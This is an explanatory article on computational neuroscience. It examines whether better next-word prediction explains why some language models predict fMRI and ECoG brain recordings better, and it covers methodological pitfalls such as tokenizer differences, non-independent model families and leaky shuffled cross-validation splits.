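# Does better next-word prediction explain why some language models predict brain activity better?

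## Brain scores, perplexity and the question of what links them

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have used language models to predict brain activity. They record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, then run the same text through a model. The model's brain score measures how well the numbers inside the model predict the recording.

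Models that predict the next word better have often had higher brain scores. Some researchers take this as a sign that the brain also understands language by predicting words. Others suspect that both scores rise for some more ordinary reason. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) calls the relationship contentious. Researchers disagree about the data, and also about what the data could show even if everyone accepted them. To follow the second disagreement, readers need to know how researchers compute the two scores.

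### What a language model computes

In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a language model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Language models predict tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, so the distinction matters only occasionally.

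A model is trained to assign these probabilities using an enormous amount of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this word would get a higher probability in the same context. An untrained model has the same design, but its weights are still random.

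A language model turns text into next-word probabilities through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new vector for each token, mixing in information from the words before it. These vectors are the model's internal states. In GPT-2 Small, an older model that appears in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers (Antonello and Huth, 2024, *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*). States in the early layers stay close to the word just read, while those in the last layers are closer to the prediction of the next word, because the model computes its output directly from them.

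A language model's internal states depend on context, unlike older word vectors. A static word embedding such as GloVe has one vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or savings, while a contextual model such as GPT-2 computes a different vector in each case.

### Scoring next-word prediction

The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a word in its context:

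surprisal(wₜ) = −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Next-word loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over a text of N words, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

next-word loss = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(next-word loss), or 2 to the power of the loss if the loss is in bits

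Suppose a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, their mean is 2.5 bits, and the perplexity is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since the whole text has a probability of 1/1,024 and the fourth root of 1,024 is about 5.7. A model that chose among about 5.7 equally likely words at every step would do as well, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

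Because the loss averages logarithms, a single word to which the model gave a very low probability can raise it sharply. If the model had given the last word a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/16, the mean would be 4 bits and the perplexity 16.

Comparing perplexity across many models is difficult partly because it is calculated per token, and models split text into tokens differently. If another model splits one of the four words in two and gives the whole text the same probability of 1/1,024, its perplexity is the fifth root of 1,024, which is 4, so it looks like a better predictor even though it isn't. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer, the component that splits the text. Some popular models also do not predict the next word. BERT, for example, learned to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides, so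 a study that includes it needs a substitute for next-word loss.

Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, which may not be the text the participants heard. Antonello and Huth measured next-word prediction on a separate set of podcast transcripts of about 54,000 words.

### How researchers make a brain score

Researchers first record participants' brain activity while they read or hear the stimulus text, most often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises in active tissue after a delay of some seconds. It typically takes a sample about every two seconds in each of many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Some studies instead use electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain. ECoG is fast enough to follow single words, but it requires surgery, so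 there are few participants and the electrodes cover only part of the brain. Many analyses use only data from the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond more to sentences than to matched non-language material.

A study with few participants can still produce a lot of data. Antonello and Huth had five participants, who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. This gave 9,189 measurements over time for each of roughly 90,000 voxels per person.

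Next, the researchers run the same text through the language model and save its internal states at every layer. They then match these states to the brain recording in time. Because an fMRI sample usually spans several words, they have to pool the states of several tokens into one vector. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) compare keeping only the last token's vector, averaging the vectors of all tokens in the sample, and summing them. The choice matters because a sum, for instance, tends to grow with the number of words, so it also carries information about how fast the speaker was talking. It matters less with ECoG, since each word can have its own stretch of recording.

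Fits to fMRI data must also account for the slow response of blood flow, usually by including several delayed copies of the states. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives an example with a sample every two seconds, in which the response at second 30 is a weighted combination of what was in the stimulus at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. Each copy has its own weights, so the fit can capture a slow response in one voxel and a quicker one in another without assuming a single response shape for the whole brain.

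The researchers then fit an encoding model for each voxel or electrode, a regression that maps the delayed states to the recorded response. It is nearly always linear, so the predicted response is a weighted sum of the values in those states. Researchers choose a linear regression because a flexible enough one could compute features that the language model never represented, and the score would then partly measure the regression.

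Even a linear fit has a great deal of freedom. With 768 numbers per state and four delays, each voxel needs 3,072 weights, and the researchers may have only some thousands of time points from which to estimate them. Ordinary least squares would use much of that freedom to fit noise. Ridge regression, which Hadidi and colleagues describe as the standard in the field, adds a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights b that minimise

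Σₜ (y(t) − b·x(t))² + λ‖b‖²

where y(t) is the voxel's response at time t, x(t) holds the delayed states, and ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero the method is ordinary least squares; as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. Voxels differ in how noisy they are, and *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* accordingly chooses λ separately for each one.

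The fit counts only once it has been tested on data that wasn't used to produce it, so researchers hold out some of the recordings. Which moments they hold out matters a good deal, because brain activity at neighbouring moments tends to be similar whatever the text. A common scheme is nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside a test portion, and an inner loop tries different values of λ on a further portion held out from the remaining data. The researchers then refit with the best value, predict the responses in the test portion, and repeat the process with other portions as the test.

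The brain score is the agreement between predicted and recorded responses in the test data. Some studies report it as a correlation, r, which measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the recorded responses, whatever their size. Others report the share of variance explained, R², which is also lowered by predictions of the wrong size and can fall below zero when the encoding model does worse than predicting the average every time. The two measures are not interchangeable, since a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to at most 9 percent of the variance.

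Some studies also divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score any model could reach. If a person hears the same story several times, the part of the response that recurs each time can come from the story, while the rest is noise from the scanner, the body or wandering attention. An encoding model makes the same prediction for every repetition, so it can explain only the part that recurs. If 40 percent of a voxel's variance recurs and an encoding model explains 10 percent of the total variance, its score relative to the ceiling is 25 percent.

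This normalisation makes noisy and clean recordings easier to compare, but a score of 100 percent would mean only that the model predicts everything the recording can reliably show, which may be a small part of what the brain was doing. The ceiling is also an estimate, and if it is too low, every normalised score is too high.

To get a single brain score for a language model, researchers average over voxels and then over participants. Each layer yields its own score, and they commonly report the best one, so a model with many layers has more chances at a high score than a model with few.

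Hadidi and colleagues call the result "neural predictivity", Antonello and Huth call it "encoding performance", and others often call it "brain alignment". Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, objects to using "alignment" for a prediction score alone and would reserve it for cases that pass stricter tests. This seems sensible, because a high brain score shows that a model's states carry information that varies with the brain's response and that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the brain arrives at that information in the same way.

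The same procedure can also give brain scores for features that don't come from language models, such as static word embeddings, the number of words per second, or the position of a sentence in its passage. Any claim about why language models predict brain activity well has to account for how well these simpler features predict it.

### Why the two scores could rise together

Predicting the next word well takes broad knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", where the next word is "flowers". A model that gives "flowers" a high probability has learned that roses, dahlias and peonies belong to one category. To expect "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to make the verb agree with "keys" rather than "cabinet". Other words become predictable only once the model tracks the topic, or which person "she" refers to. Training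 that lowers a model's perplexity therefore tends to improve how its internal states represent grammar, word meaning and topic at the same time.

The central confound is that a language model that is better at predicting words can also be better at predicting brain activity that plays no part in word prediction. For example, a voxel might become more active whenever a story turns to places and buildings, responding only to what the listener has already heard. Of two language models, the one with lower perplexity is probably also better at distinguishing the bank of a river from the bank on the high street. Its states therefore track the topic more closely, and the encoding model built on them predicts the voxel better.

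Models with low perplexity tend to be larger and to have trained on more text, and they often have longer vectors, which give the regression more predictors. Any of these differences could raise a brain score, which makes it harder to tell whether better prediction is responsible. Jia lists other factors that could raise a score without any language understanding, including stimulus timing, word frequency, and the similarity of neighbouring samples.

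### Three claims and how to test them

Discussions of brain scores often slide between three different statements:

1. The two scores correlate: across language models, lower perplexity goes with a higher brain score.
2. Better next-word prediction causes the better brain score.
3. The brain itself predicts the next word.

The correlation is the easiest to check. Researchers compute brain scores and next-word prediction scores for many models and look for a trend, as Schrimpf and colleagues did in 2021 with 43 models. The main questions are whether the trend holds when properly tested on held-out text, whether it appears in other brain recordings, and which models produce it. A few models that score poorly on both measures can create a strong correlation even if the rest show no trend.

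A correlation across existing models cannot establish that better next-word prediction causes higher brain scores, because those models differ in many other ways. Following a single model through its training is better, since its design and size stay fixed while the loss falls, but everything else the model learns is changing too. A more informative experiment is to change a model's internal states while keeping its next-word loss about the same, then measure the brain score again. If the score changes, something other than next-word loss must be responsible.

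The word "causes" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that training on next-word prediction is an effective way to produce features that happen to predict brain activity well, in which case some other kind of training might work equally well. Or it could mean that the regression uses the information about the upcoming word itself. Only the second reading is a step toward a claim about what the brain does, and researchers can test it by checking whether the states that best predict the next word also explain brain activity that other states do not.

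The idea that the brain predicts words is a claim about people, not language models. It belongs to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly anticipates its input and uses the error to correct itself. For language, the natural test is whether brain activity before a word begins already carries information about that word beyond what the previous words would explain. This test needs a method as fast as ECoG, since a two-second fMRI sample blurs several words together. Another test is whether the response to a word grows with its surprisal, which is calculated from the probability the language model gave that word. This second test doesn't use the model's internal states.

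Neither of the first two claims implies that the brain predicts words. As Antonello and Huth point out, if the brain encodes some feature, a model that also encodes it should fit the brain better, other things being equal. But a model that predicts words well can also fit the brain well without prediction being what the two share. Predictive coding could also still be true if the correlation failed to hold. Antonello and Huth, who are among the sharper critics of the argument from brain scores, still consider it plausible that the brain predicts upcoming words, but they object that this kind of evidence cannot prove it.

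## The correlation across models and how it was measured

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. Hadidi and colleagues call it the most cited study of its kind. It followed vision research, where networks that recognise objects more accurately also predict activity in the visual cortex better. Vision researchers treat that trend as evidence that the visual system computes something similar. They reason that any single network is a poor copy of the brain, but a trend across many networks can show which property makes them predict brain activity well. Schrimpf and colleagues looked for the same kind of trend in language, with next-word prediction as the main candidate for that property.

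### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

The 43 models, all of which already existed, included three static word embeddings, two recurrent networks and 38 transformers. Recurrent networks read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. In transformers, the design behind GPT and BERT, the vector for each word draws directly on the vectors of other words.

The recordings also came from earlier studies, and later papers usually refer to them by the names in this table. The noise ceiling is given as a correlation, and the last column shows how much of it the best model, GPT2-xl, reached.

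| Recordings | Participants | Stimulus text | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 (ECoG) | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 | Stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

For each layer of each model, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 80 percent of the stimuli, predicted the brain responses to the other 20 percent, and repeated this five times with different stimuli left out. They used only the language network, divided the correlation between predicted and actual responses by the noise ceiling, and reported the best layer's score. They estimated the ceiling by predicting one participant's recordings from those of the others and extrapolating to an unlimited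 number of participants.

The near-perfect scores are relative to low ceilings, so they don't mean that the models explain most of the variance in the recordings. A score of 100 percent corresponds to about 10 percent of the variance on Pereira2018 (a correlation of 0.32) and about 3 percent on Fedorenko2016. Schrimpf and colleagues later noticed that they had given the models the Pereira2018 passages in a fixed order within each topic, whereas each participant had seen them in a random order. Correcting this changed the scores very little.

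Models that predicted one set of recordings well tended to predict the others well. Brain scores correlated at 0.94 between the two experiments in Pereira2018, at 0.63 between Pereira2018 and Blank2014, and at 0.50 between Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016.

### The correlation and what its authors concluded

Next-word prediction correlated with brain score at r = 0.44, averaged over the three sets of recordings. This accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in brain score between models. The correlation was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014, and positive but not significant for Fedorenko2016.

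Schrimpf and colleagues then tested whether performance on other language tasks also correlated with brain score. They scored the models on GLUE, a standard collection of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean much the same, or whether one follows from the other. Performance on GLUE did not correlate with brain score. Next-word prediction performance also correlated at 0.67 with how well the models predicted the time people spent reading each word, while GLUE performance did not.

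Across the 43 models, brain scores after training correlated more strongly with brain scores before any training (0.74) than with next-word prediction. So some of the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring models existed before they had learned anything about predicting the next word.

The paper states its conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. According to the abstract, the results are evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". In the results section, prediction "may be a critical shared objective" of brains and language models. The discussion calls it an "intriguing possibility" that both are optimised to predict upcoming words as a way of extracting meaning efficiently. Besides the correlation, Schrimpf and colleagues cite the fact that the best-fitting models were trained to predict the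 next word.

The more cautious versions of the claim are easier to defend. The study found a correlation across models and did not test whether better prediction was the cause, yet the abstract draws a conclusion about the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They would have liked to retrain many models on many tasks, but it was too expensive. They add that even retraining might not settle the matter, because engineers had spent years selecting designs that were good at predicting words. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) removed some of the differences between ready-made models by training 36 transformers on the same text.

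### Measuring prediction with a read-out

Because static embeddings and BERT do not produce next-word probabilities, Schrimpf and colleagues trained a new linear read-out for each of the 43 models. They froze the model and trained the read-out to turn the internal states of its final layer into next-token probabilities over the 50,000 most frequent tokens. They used WikiText-2, a set of 720 Wikipedia articles with about 2 million tokens for training and 246,000 for testing, and scored each model's prediction by its perplexity on the test articles.

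Schrimpf and colleagues did this so that the internal states stayed the same as those used for the brain scores. It also made the perplexities worse than the published ones, but they checked that they could reproduce published results when they trained the whole model.

The next-word prediction score measures how much information about the next token a linear read-out can extract from a model's final layer after training on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia, which is narrower than how well the model predicts words. GPT2-xl has states of 1,600 numbers, so its read-out has 80 million weights, or about 40 for every token of training text. The brain score also comes from a linear read-out of internal states, so a model whose states hold information in an easily extracted form could do well on both measures for that reason alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GLUE tests also used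 a linear read-out and showed no correlation. But the GLUE result is ambiguous too, since a frozen model may score badly either because it lacks the information or because a linear read-out can't extract it.

The perplexities also depend on how the text was fed into the models. Hadidi and colleagues, who reused these perplexities, report that each model processed the text in separate blocks of 32 tokens. A token would then have at most 31 others before it, and about half as many on average, so the score would miss most of what a model gains from a long passage. The methods section of the 2021 paper describes feeding in tokens one after another rather than in chunks. The difference is important for models like BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word. If BERT received a whole block at once, its state for one word could already contain the next word, and the read-out would only have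 to copy it.

### Tokenizers and test texts

Each of the 43 models used its own tokenizer. Limiting the read-outs to 50,000 tokens made their vocabularies the same size, but the tokens were different pieces of text from model to model, so the perplexities were still averaged over different units.

The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by a measure of the text's length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends the number of words or the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. The four-word text from the earlier example had a probability of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of surprisal. If it is 20 bytes long, its surprisal is 0.5 bits per byte, whether a tokenizer splits it into four tokens or five. *Paloma* (2023) treats bits per byte as a compromise and favors training all the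 models with one vocabulary where possible.

Even bits per byte can favour some tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing and give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode because there are more tokens to choose from. These two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

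They also examined 85 trained versions of one network that differed mainly in their tokenizers. On four standard tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, a version's bits per byte on the test's text accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. A different tokenizer can therefore improve a model's prediction score without making the model much better at other tasks.

It is unclear how much this affected the correlation of 0.44. Random errors in the perplexities would have weakened it, so the real relation could be stronger. But the errors were probably not random, since models from the same developer often share a tokenizer. Errors shared by a developer's models could have raised or lowered the correlation.

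The test text is also a problem, because WikiText-2 consists of encyclopedia articles, while the participants in Blank2014 heard adapted fairy tales and short stories. A model trained mostly on encyclopedia text could have a low perplexity on WikiText-2 and still predict a fairy tale badly.

### Models trained for the comparison

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, avoided several of these problems by training their own models. They compared GloVe, BERT, GPT-2 and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. All had a vocabulary of 50,001 tokens, and all but GloVe had one, two or four layers. They trained the models on 240 megabytes to 4.8 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They then calculated perplexity from each model's own output on other Gutenberg books.

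The brain data were also more extensive. Fifty-one people listened to the whole of *The Little Prince* during fMRI, in nine runs of about ten minutes. The paper's examples suggest that the audiobook was in English. Pasquiou and colleagues combined the states from all layers and held out whole runs for testing. Their brain score was the average correlation over the quarter of voxels that responded most reliably, without dividing by a noise ceiling.

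The next table shows the models that trained on all the text, with perplexity first and brain score second.

| Layers | LSTM | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 / 0.096 | 30.6 / 0.080 | 17.8 / 0.090 |
| 2 | 32.1 / 0.098 | 26.2 / 0.086 | 11.6 / 0.095 |
| 4 | 31.6 / 0.100 | 23.6 / 0.099 | 9.0 / 0.106 |

Within each type, models with more layers had lower perplexity and higher brain scores. Extra layers also gave the regression more inputs, but this doesn't seem to explain the higher scores, because adding layers to untrained models left their brain scores unchanged or lowered them.

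The relation between perplexity and brain score does not hold across model types. At every depth, the LSTM had a worse perplexity than GPT-2 but a better brain score, although the gap in brain score was almost gone at four layers. Across the six LSTM and GPT-2 models, the correlation works out to about 0.1, with worse perplexity going with slightly better brain scores. This calculation excludes BERT because filling in blanked-out words is easier than predicting the next word, so its perplexities are not comparable.

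The LSTM's advantage probably owes little to training. Untrained LSTMs already had higher brain scores than untrained GPT-2 models, by 0.016 with four layers. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that an untrained LSTM gives a word much the same vector each time it appears, while an untrained transformer's vector varies more with the surrounding words. A regression can then use the LSTM's vectors to predict the brain's similar responses to repeated words such as "the". GPT-2, the better next-word predictor, gained more from training (0.045, compared with 0.031 for the LSTM), but it started from a lower brain score.

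The choice of training text produced a less expected result. These are the LSTMs with one layer:

| Training text | Perplexity | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 425 MB | 167.3 | 0.083 |
| Gutenberg, 240 MB | 46.0 | 0.097 |
| Gutenberg, 737 MB | 39.4 | 0.096 |
| Gutenberg, 2.2 GB | 35.8 | 0.093 |
| Gutenberg, 4.4 GB | 34.4 | 0.092 |
| Gutenberg and Wikipedia, 4.8 GB | 35.4 | 0.096 |

A model's perplexity depends heavily on the test text. The Wikipedia model was trained on more text than the smallest Gutenberg model, yet its perplexity on books was more than three times as high. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, such as WikiText-2, the Wikipedia model would very likely have the lower perplexity of the two, but the brain scores for *The Little Prince* would not change.

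Among the four models trained only on Gutenberg, perplexity steadily improved with more text, but the brain score fell. The falls are small, and retraining from a different random start might change them. With two layers, the brain score rose until the training text reached 2.2 gigabytes and then dropped. Still, the models differed only in the amount of training text, so if lower perplexity reliably brought a higher brain score, it should have done so here.

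Pasquiou and colleagues found that perplexity tracked brain score well when only the number of layers changed, but badly when the type of model or the training text changed. They conclude that perplexity is not a good predictor of brain score, a broader claim than their results support. Their models were also very small, with at most four layers, compared with 48 in GPT2-xl.

### Models as data points

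A correlation across models also depends on treating each model as separate evidence, which is often unrealistic. Suppose researchers test three unrelated models with perplexities of 20, 30 and 40 and brain scores of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.28. Lower perplexity goes with a higher brain score at a correlation of 0.5. This is almost no evidence of a relationship, because with three models a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 67 percent of the time if the two scores were unrelated. Now suppose each developer releases ten nearly identical versions of its model, and the researchers test all 30. The correlation is still 0.5, but the standard calculation now puts that probability at about 0.5 percent. The result appears highly significant even though the additional models provide almost no new information.

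Language models come in families whose members are similar but not identical. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even models from different developers are not independent, because they train on overlapping text and sometimes on the output of older models. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds a kind of family tree of language models. Distances in the tree predicted about 48 percent of the variance in the models' scores on standard tests.

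The 43 models tested in 2021 belong to about 14 families, including several variants each of BERT and GPT. With 43 independent models, a correlation of 0.44 would arise by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. With 14, it would arise a little over 10 percent of the time, which researchers would not normally count as significant. The effective number of independent models is probably between 14 and 43, though it could be lower because some of the families are closely related. The comparison with GLUE has a related weakness, because Schrimpf and colleagues tested the difference between the two correlations by resampling the models 1,000 times and treating each resample as an observation. Running 10,000 resamples would have made the result look more certain, even though the number of models would have been the same.

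Linguists face the same problem when they look for correlations across human languages, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes how to address this by estimating one correlation between families and another among languages within a family. For one pair of grammatical features, the estimate within families was 0.50, but the plausible range ran from −0.67 to 0.98. A similar analysis of language models might well be as inconclusive, because most model families have only a few members.

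A correlation across models can also mislead when the models form clusters. For example, three static embeddings might have perplexities of 400, 420 and 440 and brain scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.10, while three contextual models have perplexities of 20, 40 and 60 and brain scores of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30. Within each group, the correlation is zero. Across all six models, lower perplexity goes with a higher brain score at a correlation of 0.99. That correlation reflects only the difference between contextual and static models, which differ in many ways besides prediction.

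Across the six one-layer LSTMs of Pasquiou and colleagues, lower perplexity goes with a higher brain score, at a correlation of about 0.91. Without the Wikipedia model, the relation reverses, and higher perplexity goes with a higher brain score, at a correlation of about 0.75.

Schrimpf and colleagues were aware of this danger and reported that their correlation also held within each class of model. But they had only three static embeddings and two recurrent networks, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The check is therefore informative only for the transformers, which mix several families. When Hadidi and colleagues retested the result with whole passages held out, they found a significant correlation in all three sets of recordings only if they included the static embeddings.

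## Testing on held-out text: how the recordings are split

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested their encoding models on stimuli left out of the fit, but they picked those stimuli at random, which is called a shuffled split. In Pereira2018, the second sentence of a passage could end up in the test data while the first and third stayed in the training data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, sentences or stories instead. On the study's three sets of recordings, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain score depends heavily on the kind of split.

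### How a shuffled split leaks

Brain responses at neighbouring moments are similar (temporal autocorrelation) because blood oxygen changes slowly, the scanner's signal drifts, and a participant who is drowsy during one sentence is usually still drowsy during the next.

Suppose a participant is unusually alert while reading a four-sentence passage about beekeeping. One voxel's responses to the four sentences are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, compared with its usual level of about zero. A shuffled split puts the third sentence in the test data and the other three in the training data. The language model's internal states for the four sentences are similar, because the sentences share a topic and the model processes each one with the earlier ones as context. The regression therefore finds weights that turn such states into a response of about 0.8. Given the state for the third sentence, it predicts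 about 0.8, close to the true 0.9. The prediction succeeds because the participant was alert throughout the passage, which is unrelated to the passage's topic or grammar.

With a contiguous split, all four sentences are in the test data, so the training data contain no information about how alert the participant was during that passage. The encoding model has to rely on how the voxel responded to similar words or meanings in other passages.

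Each response in Pereira2018 is an average over three readings of the same passage, which dilutes such episodes but does not remove them. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, whose group also ran the 2026 re-test, had already described the problem in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They note that much of all brain activity is unrelated to the task. A shuffled split gives a model credit for any such activity that lasted throughout a passage.

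### A baseline with no language in it

To find out how much a model could gain in this way, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model, that contains only information about which moments are close together. It starts as an identity matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every sentence, ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each row is one sentence's vector, and at first no two vectors have anything in common. A Gaussian filter then blurs the table, spreading each 1 over neighbouring columns that belong to the same passage.

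Feghhi and colleagues found that a blur with a width of 2.2 sentences worked best on Pereira2018. The sentences of a four-sentence passage then have roughly these vectors, with zeros in the columns of every other passage:

| Sentence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
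| 4 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The numbers don't depend on what the passage says or whether it makes sense. For Fedorenko2016, each row stands for a word, and the blur stays within a sentence. For Blank2014, each row stands for a two-second sample, and the blur stays within a story.

With a shuffled split, some sentences of a passage are usually in the training data, so the regression can use the passage's columns to learn that passage's typical response. With a contiguous split, a held-out passage's columns are all zeros in the training data. The regression gives them no weight and predicts the same value for every held-out sentence, so the baseline scores zero by design.

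With shuffled splits, the baseline roughly matched or outscored GPT2-xl on all three sets of recordings, whichever way Hadidi and colleagues pooled the tokens. Replacing the 2021 study's ordinary least squares with ridge regression narrowed the gap on Pereira2018, but GPT2-xl was never significantly ahead.

The lack of significance means little by itself, because the samples are small, with ten participants in Pereira2018 and five in each of the other datasets. With five participants, the test that Hadidi and colleagues used can reach the 5 percent level only if GPT2-xl beats the baseline in all five. The baseline's high scores matter more, because the 2021 study treated high scores on these recordings as a sign that a model resembles the brain, and the baseline, a table of blurred ones and zeros, reached the same scores.

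Two models with equal scores could still explain different parts of the response. Hadidi and colleagues checked this with variance partitioning, which means fitting the two sets of features separately and together. The share of GPT2-xl's explained variance that the baseline also explains is

1 − (R² of both together − R² of the baseline) / R² of GPT2-xl

If the baseline alone explains 5 percent of the variance, GPT2-xl alone explains 4 percent, and the two together explain 5.8 percent, then GPT2-xl adds only 0.8 points to the baseline. The baseline accounts for the other 3.2 points, or 80 percent, of what GPT2-xl explains alone. The results with shuffled splits were as follows.

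| Recordings | Share of GPT2-xl's explained variance that the baseline accounts for | Where GPT2-xl adds significantly to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | about 20% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | about 30% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | none of 60 brain regions |

The overlap was smallest on Fedorenko2016, probably because ECoG signals change faster than blood oxygen and so have less autocorrelation. It was largest on Blank2014, where the scanner took a sample every two seconds, compared with one response about every eight seconds in Pereira2018. The Blank2014 figure is also the least reliable, because GPT2-xl explains so little variance on that dataset that the formula divides by a number close to zero. In the 2024 paper, the baseline explained about 104 times as much variance on Blank2014 as GPT2-xl did.

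These percentages do not measure how much of GPT2-xl's score is an artefact. Some of the variance that the baseline explains may be a response to the language, because sentences from one passage are more alike in meaning than sentences from different passages. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that these recordings cannot be used to separate that response from the artefact. A high score under a shuffled split is therefore uninformative.

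When Hadidi and colleagues switched to contiguous splits, GPT2-xl's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero, the baseline's score, on all three datasets. The model's states therefore carry some information that transfers to new text, but very little on Blank2014. Feghhi and colleagues tested each of that dataset's 60 regions separately and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, GPT2-xl did not predict any of them better than a constant.

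### Different layers come out best

Shuffling raises some scores more than others, which changes how layers or models compare. Hadidi and colleagues scored all 48 layers of GPT2-xl on Pereira2018 with both kinds of split. The early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.60 using the last token's vector, −0.86 using averaged tokens and −0.85 using summed tokens. Layers that scored higher with one kind of split therefore tended to score lower with the other.

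The pattern was less consistent on other datasets. On Blank2014 the correlation was negative for averaged and summed tokens but positive (0.46) for the last token. On Fedorenko2016 it was between 0.52 and 0.61 in every case.

This matters for claims about prediction because the last layers of a language model are closest to its next-word probabilities. A good fit to brain activity in those layers could suggest that the brain represents upcoming words too, but on Pereira2018 the fit depends on the shuffled split.

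The 2021 study found that GPT-style models had higher brain scores than BERT-style models, which process each word using the words after it as well as those before it. When Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and the best way of pooling tokens for each model, they found no consistent advantage for GPT-style models on any of the recordings.

They also found that models which did well on one set of recordings no longer reliably did well on the others. All nine correlations between sets were significant under shuffled splits, but only one was significant under contiguous splits and without static embeddings. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported agreement between the three sets, which seemed to show that they measured one underlying property of the models. Some of that agreement probably came from the leak, which affects all three.

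### Retesting the correlation with next-word prediction

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the 2021 study's best-known test with 36 of its 43 models, including 34 contextual models and two static word embeddings. They calculated new brain scores using ridge regression and contiguous splits, and kept the published perplexities so that only the brain scores would differ.

Across all 36 models, lower perplexity correlated significantly with a higher brain score on all three sets of recordings. Across only the 34 contextual models, none of the correlations was significant. This held whether Hadidi and colleagues used the last token, the average, the sum, or the best of these for each model.

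With shuffled splits, the correlation among the 34 contextual models was significant in 6 of 12 cases. The cases appear to be three sets of recordings, each scored with three ways of pooling tokens and with the best of the three. Shuffled and contiguous splits had the same number of test items, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference. Plausibly, models that make more use of context predict words better and also give the sentences of a passage more similar states, so they would benefit more from the leak. But even with shuffled splits the correlation was not significant in half of the cases, so it was never very robust among contextual models.

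Hadidi and colleagues also tested GPT-style and BERT-style models separately under contiguous splits. The only significant correlation was for GPT-style models on Pereira2018, using the last token's vector (p = 0.022). With this many tests, one such result could easily occur by chance.

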